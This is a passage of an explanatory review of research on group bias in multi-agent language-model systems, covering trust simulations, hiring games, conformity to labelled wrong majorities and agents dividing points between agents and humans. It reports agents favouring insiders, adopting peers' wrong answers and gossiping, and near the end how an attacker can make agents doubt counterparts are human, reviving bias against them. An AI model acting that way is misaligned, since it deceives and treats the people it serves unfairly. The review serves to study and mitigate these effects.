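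| Falcon | 0.021 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Mistral | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Llama | 0.019 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Gemma | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| OLMo | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

Lee also tested whether the agents had split into clusters by linking any two whose average trust in each other was at least 0.6, then calculating the network's assortativity. Assortativity is 1 if every link joins two members of the same group, and it falls as more links cross between groups. With labels visible, it was 0.093 on Qwen3, 0.083 on Falcon, and slightly below zero on the other four models.

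Lee counts only values above zero as clustering, which is slightly too strict. Each agent has nine insiders and ten outsiders to link to, so a network that ignored groups would score about −0.05. The hidden-label networks scored close to this, between −0.048 and −0.070. Against that baseline, Gemma (−0.006), Mistral (−0.012) and Llama (−0.021) also clustered slightly once the labels were visible, while OLMo barely changed.

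### From one turn to 500

Qwen3 had the largest bias, and its numbers show how a difference on each turn becomes a gap in trust. It complimented insiders 14.6 percentage points more often than outsiders and cooperated with them 15.8 points more often. Multiplying each difference by the trust that the action adds gives the action homophily:

*0.146 × 0.15 + 0.158 × 0.20 ≈ 0.054*

There are 20 × 19 = 380 trust scores, one for each agent's trust in each other agent. Over 500 turns, an agent therefore acts toward any particular partner about 500 ÷ 380 ≈ 1.3 times. Because friendly actions count in both directions, each trust score gets about 2.6 chances to rise, and the expected gap is:

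*2.6 × 0.054 ≈ 0.14*

The actual gap was 0.100. Much of the shortfall probably comes from the upper limit on trust. A score that starts at 0.5 reaches 1 after three or four friendly actions, and further friendly actions can't raise it. Insiders reach the limit sooner, which narrows the gap. The other models' results fit this explanation. Falcon, which mostly stayed neutral, came closest to its expected gap, and OLMo, which mostly cooperated, fell furthest short.

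The simulation's rules account for much of the growth. Counting each friendly action twice roughly doubles the gap, and the rest of the growth comes from a small difference adding up over many turns. The gap would have widened even if the agents had been as biased on turn 500 as on turn 1. The gap is also modest, since 0.100 is less than the effect of a single compliment.

The agents may have become more biased as well. They could see their trust scores, so an agent that trusted insiders more might have treated them better for that reason, which would have raised the insiders' scores again. The average of 0.054 includes any such feedback. Lee did not report a version with the scores hidden, which would have shown how much the feedback contributed. Unlike Chen's design, Lee's also cannot separate the effect of labels from the effect of history, because agents that saw labels also had a growing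 history.

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* provides better evidence that behavior itself can change. When all the participants were AI agents, their choices between groups became steadily more biased from the early rounds to the late ones. This measure did not use a trust formula to add up the result.

Lee found that trust bias was still growing at turn 500 and expects longer runs to produce larger gaps. The gap may keep growing for a while, but under these rules it would eventually shrink. In the runs for which Lee published full counts, agents almost never criticized or gossiped, so trust could hardly fall. Outsiders still received some friendly actions, so given enough turns their scores would also reach 1 and the gap would close. A real system in which trust fades, or in which agents choose their own partners, could behave very differently.

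### When cooperation is scarce

In Lee's simulation, average trust bias was lower in all six models when cooperation was rationed, the opposite of what realistic group conflict theory predicts. The drop was large in Qwen3, Llama and Mistral, but too small to be meaningful in Falcon and Gemma. Lee tested only whether rationing increased the bias, and found no significant increase in any model.

Part of the drop on Qwen3 is mechanical, because the ration limited how often the model could cooperate with insiders, which had been one of the main ways it favored them. This doesn't explain the drop on Llama, which hardly ever cooperated in the rationed runs. It gave compliments instead, which were unlimited, and their share rose from about 85% to 93% of all actions. That left less room to treat outsiders differently. The prompt mentioned the ration on every turn, and that reminder may have been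 enough to change how the model acted.

The experiment is a weak test of the theory in any case, because Lee's agents, unlike the boys in Sherif's camps, were not competing for anything. Each agent had its own ration, which the other group could not reduce.

Lee came closer to real competition in separate runs by telling agents in the prompt that the groups were competing and that sticking together could give their own group an advantage. Trust bias was lower than under the ordinary prompt on four models, including Qwen3, where it fell from 0.100 to 0.049, and slightly higher on Falcon and OLMo. Llama, Mistral and Gemma responded by complimenting almost everyone, in 98% to 99% of turns.

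Qwen3 also began to gossip, which it had almost never done before, and did so 7.4 percentage points more often when its partner was an outsider. Talk of competition therefore reduced its overall bias but introduced a more hostile behavior, which measuring only the trust gap would not reveal.

### Who received each action

Counting these agents' actions overall reveals little of their bias. When Lee made the labels visible, Llama complimented insiders 11.9 percentage points more often than outsiders, but no action's share of its total changed by more than 0.6 points. The extra compliments for insiders and the missing ones for outsiders almost canceled out in the total.

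The totals changed noticeably for four models, but not in a way that suggested bias. About 10 percentage points of Qwen3's actions shifted from compliments to cooperation, which looks like an improvement. No model criticized or gossiped more. The bias appeared only when Lee separated the actions in the same logs by recipient.

Lee reports that agents on five of the six models commonly chose the friendly action for insiders and the neutral one for outsiders. In one example, a Qwen3 agent with the personality "diplomatic and fair" had the same trust score, 0.50, for an insider and an outsider. It greeted the outsider neutrally on one turn and complimented the insider on the next.

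Whether this gap counts as favoritism or hostility depends on the baseline. In Lee's figures for Falcon, average trust was about 0.67 toward both groups when labels were hidden. When labels were visible, trust in insiders stayed at 0.670 and trust in outsiders dropped to 0.624. With the hidden-label runs as the baseline, Falcon showed almost no in-group favoritism, and nearly the whole gap was out-group hostility. The agents showed this hostility by withholding friendly gestures and did not attack anyone.

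The models still showed bias when group labels appeared less often. Lee tested a version that named only the agent's own group and its partner's, which cut the number of labels in each prompt from as many as 21 to 2. The models kept between 34% and 80% of their bias.

Lee also asked the agents to explain each action. When labels were visible, the agents mentioned a group by name in 7% to 31% of their explanations, compared with about 1% or less when labels were hidden. One Qwen3 agent justified a neutral response with "Since we are from rival groups and have no prior interaction". The prompt contained no mention of rivalry, so the model had added it. The required format put the action first and the explanation last, so an explanation could be a justification for a choice already made. The explanations are therefore weaker evidence of deliberate reasoning about groups than Lee takes them to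 be.

### Bias from too little exploration

In Lee's simulation, the agents were biased as soon as they saw a label. An agent can also start with no group preference and develop one from a few early experiences.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a hiring game in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. The model advises the mayor of a fictional city whose residents come from four villages: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it is shown a job opening and one applicant from each village, recommends one of them, and is told whether the hire succeeded. It earns a point for every success. Every applicant has a 90% chance of succeeding at every job, but the model is not told this.

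Suppose the model recommends a Tufa as a doctor and the hire succeeds, as nine in ten do. That success favors choosing a Tufa for the next medical job, and nothing prompts the model to try a Weki, so it never gets evidence that a Weki would have done just as well. This doesn't lower the model's score, because all the groups are equally good, but it harms the groups the model shuts out.

The idea that bias grows through repeated interaction comes from research on people. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) argued that sensible choices about whom to interact with can leave someone with false beliefs about whole groups.

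To measure the result, Wu and colleagues sorted the jobs into four classes, according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors, for example, rank high on both and janitors rank low on both. The researchers then calculated a stratification index:

*stratification = 2 − average entropy of the groups' job classes*

Entropy measures how evenly a group's jobs are spread over the four classes. It is 2 bits if the spread is equal and 0 if all the jobs are in one class. The index therefore runs from 0, for no segregation, to 2, when each group gets jobs from only one class.

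Assigning jobs at random gave an index of 0.25, because 40 hires rarely divide evenly. Human players scored 0.84. The leading models of the time averaged 1.39, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 1.79 and OpenAI's o3 at 1.83. Newer and larger models generally segregated the groups more than older ones, although newer models usually do better on tests that look for familiar prejudices one question at a time. This may be because more capable models are better at finding patterns in their results, including those that arose by chance.

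The jobs each village ended up with usually varied from run to run, so the invented names do not explain most of the segregation. When Claude Sonnet 4 answered without reasoning first, its results were more consistent between runs, and the names or their order in the prompt may have influenced those results.

Wu and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **More randomness.** Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more varied, produced no significant improvement on three of the four models tested.
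- **More failures.** With a 10% chance of success, models had to try other groups, and segregation fell. On GPT-4o it fell to the level of random assignment, but it rose again when the researchers gave each job a more realistic success rate.
- **More information about individuals.** In a similar game about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average. Adding hair color and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42.
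- **A reward for variety.** The researchers paid a bonus of 1 ÷ (1 + *n*), where *n* is how many people from that group the model had already hired for that class of job. Nearly all the models then segregated less than random assignment would, although Gemini 2.5 Flash remained biased.

Offering the models a bonus for variety helped more than asking them to be fair. However, the bonus would lower the number of successful hires if the groups did differ in skill.

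The model in this game doesn't belong to any of the villages, so its bias is not in-group favoritism. But an agent that mostly works with its own team will have most of its early successes with teammates, and the same reasoning would lead it to keep choosing them.

### Agents that start with no human text

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human loyalties, so it is hard to tell which of their biases come from experience. Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, avoided this problem by using reinforcement-learning agents that had not been trained on any text. Such agents start out acting at random and learn from rewards. These ones received their world as pixels and had no built-in concept of groups.

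The researchers trained eight red agents and eight blue ones on a simple game. Agents collected colored resources and could then interact with each other, and both earned more if they had collected similar resources. An agent's own color had no effect on its reward. The agents spent part of their training only with their own color and part in mixed groups, usually six of one color and two of the other. At intervals, the researchers copied each agent and let the copy choose between a red partner and a blue one.

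Both groups came to prefer partners of their own color. The preference faded as training continued, and it faded faster in agents that had more contact with the other group. Agents that never met the other color stayed the most biased. The paper attributes the preference to familiarity, since agents had more practice with their own color and so learned first that approaching it brought rewards.

The bias remained very strong when a wall let agents of the two colors see each other but not interact. It disappeared when the researchers changed the layout so that nearly all encounters were between agents of different colors.

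Another version gave each agent a single distinguishing pixel and made one agent in each group less rewarding to deal with. When the penalty was moderate, agents learned to avoid the bad partner in their own group but had more trouble identifying the one in the other group. Runs where this difference was larger also had a larger group bias, with correlations of about 0.6 over 13 runs. An agent that cannot tell outsiders apart may penalize all of them for one outsider's behavior. This resembles Chen's finding that the smallest models favored a stingy insider over a generous outsider, although those models had the relevant history in their prompts.

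More contact reduced bias in the study by Köster and colleagues, whereas a longer history increased it in Chen's societies, probably because the agents had different experiences. Köster and colleagues made outsiders exactly as rewarding as insiders, and no agent could avoid outsiders permanently. Chen's agents mostly saw groups favor their own members, so more rounds gave them more evidence that outsiders would give them little. Putting agents from different groups together is therefore likely to help only if they treat each other well.

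One unbiased agent cannot do much about a biased population. In one experiment, an agent trained with equal experience of both colors was placed among biased agents. It still interacted more with its own color, because the others' choices limited whom it could meet.

A preference based on appearance can last even when it leaves the agent worse off. In *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents*, color was a rough guide to how good a partner was. Most agents kept choosing by color after seeing how their partners behaved, although choosing by behavior would have earned them more.

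These experiments show that bias can arise without human text or the need for self-esteem that social identity theory assumes, but not that language models acquire bias this way. The agents' neural networks changed over millions of steps, while a language model in a multi-agent system usually keeps the same network and adapts only to what is in its prompt.

### How group size changes the outcome

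The number of agents can also change what a population does, even if every agent runs on the same model. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a naming game. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Agents remember their last five encounters. The population usually settles on one word.

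Running thousands of language-model agents would have been very expensive. An agent with this memory can be in only 1,365 states, so the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word in every state and used those probabilities to simulate large populations. They used four models and eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive, such as "straight" and "gay".

For each pair, they compared the word an agent preferred before any encounters with the word on which the population settled. The outcome took three forms:

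- **Amplification.** The agents started with a preference, and the population adopted that word more often than the preference alone would suggest.
- **Creation.** The agents started with no preference, but populations settled on one word more often than the other.
- **Reversal.** The population settled on the word that its agents had initially liked less. Single Llama agents preferred "straight", for example, but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

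Outcomes were more predictable in larger populations. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the chance that the population settled on "African" was 60% with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and essentially 100% with 1,000. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

In a small population, a few lucky matches early on can decide the result. In a large one, this luck averages out, and what matters is how the model responds to a mixture of past successes and failures. Flint and colleagues described the large-population case with an equation:

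*dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)*

Here *xₖ* is the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, and *Pₖ(i, j)* is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting one in state *j*. The first term counts agents leaving state *k*, and the second counts agents entering it. If all agents remember only the same word, the population stays as it is, so consensus is possible on either word. For most models and word pairs, either only one consensus is stable, or both are stable but the population's starting point always leads to the same one.

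This explains how a population can reverse its members' preference. The starting preference is that of an agent with an empty memory, and every agent has something in memory after its first encounter. Populations of different models can also settle on different options even when the models start with similar preferences. When the options were "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies, but populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

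The agents in this game had no groups, so the study does not show that in-group bias grows with population size. It uses "misalignment" to mean that a population departs from its members' individual preferences, not from human values. Still, its results are a reason to be careful with findings from populations of one size. Lee used 20 agents and Chen mostly used 8, and neither tested whether the same models would be more biased, less biased or biased in the other direction in a population of 1,000.

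## Whose answers agents believe

Chen's agents copied the way their group shared points, a choice with no right answer. With factual questions, researchers can test whether a group label makes an agent abandon a correct answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested this on 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

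### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

The experiment adapts Asch's conformity experiment. A model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. If it was right, the researchers asked the question again in a fresh prompt that listed the answers of seven other "participants", who had all chosen the same wrong option. The participants' answers were scripted, and each was a letter with no argument. The nine tasks included a text version of Asch's line matching, science questions and logic puzzles. In the main runs, the model had to reply with a letter and no reasoning.

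The score is the share of these trials in which the model switched to the peers' answer:

*conformity rate = trials answered with the peers' wrong answer ÷ all scored trials*

A trial is scored only if the model had answered correctly on its own. If it then switched to some other wrong option, the trial counts toward the total but not as conformity.

Without group labels, the conformity rate averaged 13.3%, the neutral baseline. The researchers then added a sentence telling the model its group and put a group label beside each peer's answer. They tested three group divisions: an arbitrary one between Group Blue and Group Green, one between AI assistants and humans, and one between the model's own family and GPT models.

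| Boundary | Wrong majority from own group | Wrong majority from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

On average, a shared label raised conformity by about 3 points over the baseline, and an outsider label lowered it by nearly 6. The first effect is favoritism and the second is hostility, though "hostility" is a strong word for disregarding someone's answer. Disregarding outsiders also made the models more accurate here, because the majority was always wrong.

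The evidence is weaker for the increase than for the drop. The increase is barely statistically significant, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. For model families, the increase was not significant. The researchers trace this to one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which conformed 40.8% of the time without labels and less often with any label. Without that model, the increase is about 4 to 5 points and significant for all three boundaries.

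The arbitrary colors had the largest overall effect. Swapping them changed the results by less than a percentage point, so a preference for the word "Blue" does not explain the effect. The result for model families is harder to interpret because the other family was always GPT. The models may have discounted GPT specifically rather than all other families.

### Why models did not discount humans

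Conformity to a wrong human majority was 11.8%, not significantly below the baseline. Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations. Developers train models to take human input seriously, which might offset the models' usual tendency to give outsiders' answers less weight. Or the models may have assumed that the unlabeled participants were human, in which case the label "human" added no information.

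If the second explanation is right, the baseline for this boundary is not neutral, but comparing AI and human majorities directly avoids the problem. Models followed the AI majority 5.6 points more often than the human majority. The gap was 12.2 points between Blue and Green and 9.5 between families. So the boundary between AI and humans mattered least overall, even though the AI label produced the largest increase over the baseline.

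A source's expertise may influence agents more than whether it is human. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models how others had answered a yes-or-no question and attributed the answers to human experts, friends or other language models. On reading-comprehension questions, the models followed nine wrong experts 36.5% of the time and nine wrong language models 16.0% of the time. They followed friends about as often as they followed other language models.

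The researchers also compared the influence of one human with that of one language model. When a model changed its answer on the reading questions, it moved toward the human's answer 91% of the time if the human was an expert, but only 40% of the time if the human was a friend. The human participants in the study by Soffer and colleagues had no stated expertise, so they resembled the friends more than the experts.

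Models' stated trust in a source poorly predicts whether they follow it. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that older models, such as GPT-3.5, rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. When the models had to bet on one of the two, they chose the algorithm more often.

### The comparison with people

This work builds on a human experiment reported in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990). According to InThinking's *Abrams et al (1990)*, a teaching summary, 50 psychology students each judged the lengths of lines alongside three confederates. The experimenters introduced the confederates either as fellow psychology students or as students of ancient history. On nine trials the confederates all gave the same wrong answer. Some subjects then answered aloud, while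 others wrote their answers privately.

Subjects who answered aloud conformed on 58% of these trials when the confederates were psychologists and on 8% when they were historians. When subjects answered in private, the rates were 33% and 26%, and the difference was not significant.

Soffer and colleagues compare their results with those from the experiment's public conditions and with a 32% baseline that they treat as neutral. InThinking's figures show that 32% is the average over all four conditions, and in all of them the subjects knew which group the confederates came from. The experiment therefore had no neutral baseline, so it cannot separate favoritism from hostility in the 50-point gap between the public conditions. Asch's experiments without group labels do not settle the question either. *The power of social influence* (2023) gives an error rate of 36.8% for Asch's original study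 and an average of 25% for 44 close replications. Resistance to outsiders accounts for more of the gap if the baseline is 36.8%, but following insiders accounts for more if it is 25%.

Soffer and colleagues conclude that group labels affect models much less than people. The gap between the two majorities was 9 points for models and 50 for people who answered aloud. But people who answered privately may be a fairer comparison. People conform partly to avoid open disagreement with a group and partly because they take its answers as evidence. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018) explain in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* that answering privately should remove most of the first motive. A model answering a single prompt also has no group watching it. Among people who answered privately, the gap was about 7 points, close to the models' 9.

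That private figure comes from only about a dozen people per condition. *Peer influence* (Stallen, Smidts and Sanfey, 2013) found an even smaller gap, with people's estimates matching an insider's on 67.8% of trials and an outsider's on 65.4%. People conformed more than the models overall, but it is not clear that group membership affected their private judgments more than the models'.

### When one peer gives the right answer

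In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. To test whether an ally also helps models, Soffer and colleagues had the fourth of the seven peers answer correctly. Without group labels, average conformity barely changed, going from 13.3% to 14.1%. It fell slightly in the four largest models and rose in five of the smaller ones. Smaller models usually abandoned the wrong answer only when allies nearly outnumbered the other peers.

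With group labels, the effect depended on which group the ally came from:

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from model's own group | Ally from other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Models were more likely to follow their own group's mistake when an outsider gave the correct answer. In one prompt, for example, six AI assistants classified a student's untested proposal as a theory, while one human correctly called it a hypothesis. Across all questions that divided the groups into AI and human, adding the human raised how often models agreed with the wrong AI majority from 17.4% to 20.0%. The increase was larger for the other two group divisions, at 5 to 6 percentage points.

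This may be because the outsider makes the group boundary more noticeable. When all seven peers are Blue, the label doesn't distinguish between them. Once a Green peer disagrees, the wrong answer becomes the Blue answer and the right one becomes the Green answer. If a model tends to agree with Blue and disagree with Green, both tendencies then favor the wrong answer. This would also explain why an insider who contradicts a wrong outsider majority helps the model resist it.

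When a company combines models from several developers, labeling each answer with its source could make it harder for one developer's agent to correct a mistake that several of another developer's agents share.

### What reasoning changes

Soffer and colleagues repeated the experiments but told the models to explain their reasoning before answering, a technique known as chain of thought. Conformity without labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. With labels, it was 8.1% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and 5.6% when it came from the other group. Neither average differs significantly from the 6.7% baseline, and the researchers conclude that reasoning neutralizes both effects.

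That conclusion is a little too strong, because reasoning removed most of the group effect but not all of it. The difference between the two majorities shrank from 9.1 points to 2.4 but remained statistically significant. The remaining difference was about 3 points for the color groups and for model families, and close to zero for AI and humans.

Reasoning also made allies more useful. On average, a correct outsider no longer increased conformity to a wrong in-group majority, and a correct insider lowered conformity to a wrong outsider majority from 5.6% to 3.9%.

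Soffer and colleagues warn against relying on reasoning alone. Reasoning costs more to run, so companies may limit it, and other research suggests that it can make models less willing to accept a majority that is right. The researchers recommend having each agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. Voting improves accuracy only to the extent that the agents' errors are independent, and an agent that copies its group adds no new evidence.

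### Safety labels on peers

The researchers also tested whether information about trustworthiness could override group membership. They labeled some peers "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" and others "unaligned" or "unaudited". They told the model that it had the same kind of safety credential, that it lacked one, or nothing about itself. These figures are for answers without reasoning:

| What the model was told about itself | Wrong majority has credential | Wrong majority lacks credential | Majority has credential, correct ally lacks it |
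|---|---|---|---|
| Has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% | 35.8% |
| Nothing | 19.6% | 6.2% | 28.6% |
| Lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% | 23.8% |

The peers' credentials had a large effect even when the model was told nothing about itself. Group membership still mattered. When the majority lacked the credential, the model conformed 11.8% of the time if it also lacked the credential and 2.9% of the time if it had it.

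The last column suggests that a correct ally can increase conformity even without group loyalty. A model with no information about its own status could not count either side as its own group, yet the ally without a credential still raised conformity from 19.6% to 28.6%, apparently through distrust of the ally alone. The same distrust could explain part of the effect of a correct outsider in the earlier experiments.

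A safety credential is also weak evidence that someone can answer a science question. The models could not check such credentials, so an attacker could gain influence just by claiming one. Soffer and colleagues therefore recommend that the surrounding software verify agents' identities.

### Agents with similar personas

Many developers give agents a persona, such as "a 35-year-old software engineer". In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) defined groups by how similar the agents' personas were. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B.

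For each agent's persona, the researchers had a language model write six others, ranging from "completely unrelated" (0) to "almost same" (1). They counted personas at 0.6 or above as the in-group and those at 0.4 or below as the out-group. The agent answered a question alone, then saw answers from one peer of each kind and answered again. In the main test both peers were wrong, and each gave a different wrong answer. The measure of bias, which the paper calls the Tribe Coefficient, covers only questions the agent had first answered correctly:

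*bias = rate of adopting the similar peer's error − rate of adopting the dissimilar peer's error*

The bias generally increased with the difference in similarity between the two peers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4o's bias was 4.3 points when the difference was 0.2 and 20.8 points when it was 1.0. Qwen3-8B's bias rose from 0 to 35.5 points over the same range. The bias nearly disappeared when the agents couldn't see the peers' personas.

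The effect is smaller when an agent hears from only one peer. When that peer was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the error 38.3% of the time if the peer was similar and 30.8% if not. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 75.5% and 72.6%. Across all the models and question sets, the gap ranged from 2 to 12 percentage points. Personas therefore seem to matter most when an agent has to choose between two peers who disagree, and a model like Qwen3-8B often accepts a wrong answer whether or not the peer is similar.

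Lei and colleagues also tested what happens when an outsider is right, which shows the cost of discounting outsiders. When the peers' personas differed most, GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was as follows:

- 52.8% when both peers were wrong
- 58.0% when only the dissimilar peer was right
- 87.0% when only the similar peer was right

A correct answer from a similar peer raised accuracy by 34 points, compared with only 5 points for one from a dissimilar peer. Correct answers from dissimilar peers did not improve DeepSeek-V3's accuracy. They raised Qwen3-8B's by about 22 points, though correct answers from similar peers raised it far more.

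Lei and colleagues tried three changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The first told the agent to judge each answer on its factual correctness and ignore who gave it. The second made the agent list reasons why each peer might be wrong and then why each might be right. The third had it imagine advice from a neutral logician and a skeptic. All three reduced the bias, and the plain instruction to ignore identity worked best. The other two also require several extra steps. But the researchers tested these changes on only one model and one set of questions.

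### Reasonable caution or bias

It may be sensible for an agent to give less weight to answers from unfamiliar agents. Soffer and colleagues call discounting an unreliable source "a reasonable prior". The question is whether such caution can explain these results.

Expertise might explain why agents with personas believe some peers over others. A data scientist may be more likely than an artist to answer a technical question correctly, so a model playing a software engineer has some reason to prefer the data scientist. But expertise cannot easily explain a general preference for similar peers, because the peer most similar to an artist is another artist, who may have no such advantage on technical questions. Trials in which the dissimilar peer is clearly better qualified would help separate expertise from favoritism.

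Whether a model's trust in a source is reasonable depends on what the model could know. Bajaj and Tiganj made every source in their experiment right half the time, so the "expert" label carried no information about accuracy. But a model that saw one question at a time could not discover this, and outside the experiment experts usually do know more, so following them was a reasonable guess.

The colors are a better test because nobody has reason to think that Green participants know less than Blue ones. The gap was largest for colors. If caution were the explanation, it should have been smaller for colors than for the more meaningful labels.

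The ally experiment is also hard to explain as caution. Suppose a question has four options and a peer is right with probability *p*, choosing at random among the three wrong options otherwise. The peer's answer then makes the option it names more likely, relative to any other option, by a factor of:

*p ÷ ((1 − p) ÷ 3)*

If an insider is right 70% of the time, the factor is 7. If an outsider is right only 40% of the time, it is 2. A cautious agent would give the outsider's answer less weight but should still count it in favor of the option. At 25%, which is guessing, the factor is 1 and the agent should ignore the answer. The agent has reason to move away from a peer's answer only if the peer does worse than guessing.

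The results with unanimous outsiders fit this kind of caution, since the outsiders still persuaded the models some of the time. The result with the correct outsider does not fit, because conformity rose by nearly 5 points when that peer replaced one vote for the wrong answer with a vote for the right one. Losing a wrong vote and gaining a right one should both have lowered conformity.

Caution could still explain the results if the models saw the other group as opponents who might mislead them. The prompt assigned the model to Group Blue without saying why the groups existed or whether everyone was trying to answer correctly. Researchers could test this by telling the models that the groups were assigned at random and that everyone wanted the right answer. Until then, the color results are good evidence that an uninformative label changes what models believe, but weaker evidence that loyalty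 is the reason.

### Harder questions and newer models

Both studies found that agents were influenced more on harder questions. In the experiments by Soffer and colleagues, each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for other models. Across 57 academic subjects, Lei and colleagues found that GPT-4o's bias toward similar peers was larger where its accuracy was lower, with a correlation of −0.70. An uncertain agent has more reason to consult others, but uncertainty doesn't justify choosing them by an irrelevant trait.

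Newer models get more of these questions right, so one might expect them to conform less. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model chose a word to complete a sentence, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked a word the model chose less often.

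Ten participants raised that word's share of answers by an average of 49 percentage points when the model sometimes wrote it unprompted. The increase was 30 points when the model had never written the word but its meaning was close to that of the model's favorite. There was no increase when the meaning was very different. Five participants had nearly as much influence as ten.

These models will therefore probably resist a group that is plainly wrong about a fact, whatever its label. Group labels are more likely to matter in judgments with several defensible answers, such as whether code is good enough to release. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a few agents could also lead a model far from its original view in small, plausible steps. Their prompts did not mention groups, so their results do not show whether agents from the model's own group could do this more easily.

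## How agents treat counterparts they believe are human

The models that Soffer and colleagues tested gave less weight to answers from a rival color or model family, but not significantly less to answers from humans. Agents might make a similar exception for humans when they divide resources. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Zongwei Wang and colleagues found that agents favored their own group over another group of agents, but split points evenly when the other group was human. The even split depended on the agents believing that the others were human.

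### Thirteen ways to divide the points

Wang and colleagues ran 64 agents on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and gave each the profile of a boarding school student. In one setting, they divided the agents at random into two groups of 32. In the other, they put all 64 in one group and told them that a second group consisted entirely of humans, though no humans took part.

The task was similar to the one Tajfel gave the schoolboys. On each trial, an agent picked one column from a table with thirteen columns and two rows, one row for each recipient. When the recipients were an insider and an outsider, the insider had the top row. Column 1 was best for the insider, column 7 gave both recipients the same amount, and the columns after 7 increasingly favored the outsider.

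The table came in three versions, which differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained. The loss was about two points in the double-penalty version, one in the equal-penalty version and half a point in the half-penalty version. These are some of the payoffs, with the insider's points first:

| Version | Column 1 | Column 4 | Column 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 12 and −21 | 6 and −9 | 0 and 0 |
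| Equal-penalty | 18 and 6 | 15 and 9 | 12 and 12 |
| Half-penalty | 19 and −14 | 7 and −8 | −2 and −2 |

The agents also divided points between two insiders and between two outsiders. An agent that ignores groups should choose about the same column whoever the recipients are, so its bias is the shift between one kind of pair and another:

*bias = column chosen for two insiders − column chosen for an insider and an outsider*

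If an agent using the equal-penalty table picks column 7 for two insiders but column 4 for an insider and an outsider, its bias is 7 − 4 = 3 columns. In column 4, the insider gets 15 points and the outsider gets 9, whereas an even split would have given them 12 each.

### What changed when the other group was human

The table shows the average column the agents chose:

| Version | All agents: two insiders | All agents: insider and outsider | Human out-group: two insiders | Human out-group: insider and human |
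|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.70 | 6.73 |
| Equal-penalty | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.91 | 6.72 |
| Half-penalty | 6.78 | 2.84 | 7.05 | 6.95 |

When both groups were agents, the bias was 2.1, 2.7 and 3.9 columns in the three versions. When the other group was human, it was 0.2 columns or less and not statistically significant. In the equal-penalty version, where each column moves one point between the two recipients, the average choice gave an insider 14.8 points and an outside agent 9.2. When the outsider was human, the insider received 12.3 points and the outsider 11.7.

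The bias among agents was largest where favoritism did the least damage. Moving from column 7 to column 1 lowers the recipients' combined total by 9 points in the double-penalty version but raises it by 9 in the half-penalty version. An agent that cares somewhat about the total would therefore favor insiders more in the half-penalty version, even if it were equally loyal to them in all three versions.

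The agents' explanations matched their choices. One agent, Student 32 in Group A, picked column 7 for two insiders and for two outsiders, citing fairness in both cases. For an insider and an outsider, it picked column 1 and wrote, "I want to support my own group member the most". When Wang and colleagues swapped the rows of the equal-penalty table, the choices moved toward the other end, so a preference for low column numbers doesn't explain the result.

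The bias returned when agents came to doubt that the other group was human, and Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker can manipulate this belief. The resulting bias against humans ranged from 0.4 to 4.9 columns, at its largest exceeding the bias among agents. They also tried a simple defense that keeps agents from storing unverified claims about identity as facts. In a small test, it brought the choices back close to the middle column.

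The paper describes these agents as uncertain, but the researchers had pushed them toward believing that their counterparts were not human. They did not test agents with ordinary doubt, such as a customer-service agent that can't tell whether it is talking to a person or a bot.

### A norm about humans or a response to wording

Wang and colleagues think the model has learned both a general group bias from human writing and a norm about how to treat humans. In their view, the norm restrains the bias only when the agent believes it is dealing with a human.

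If there is such a norm, it is one of fairness rather than deference. Deferential agents would have chosen columns past 7, which give humans more than insiders. On average, the agents chose the even split at column 7 or just short of it.

The bias among agents is probably exaggerated, because the agents lost nothing by giving, and Chen found that this greatly inflates the effect of a group label. But they also lost nothing by giving when the other group was human, so this cannot explain why the bias disappeared in that case.

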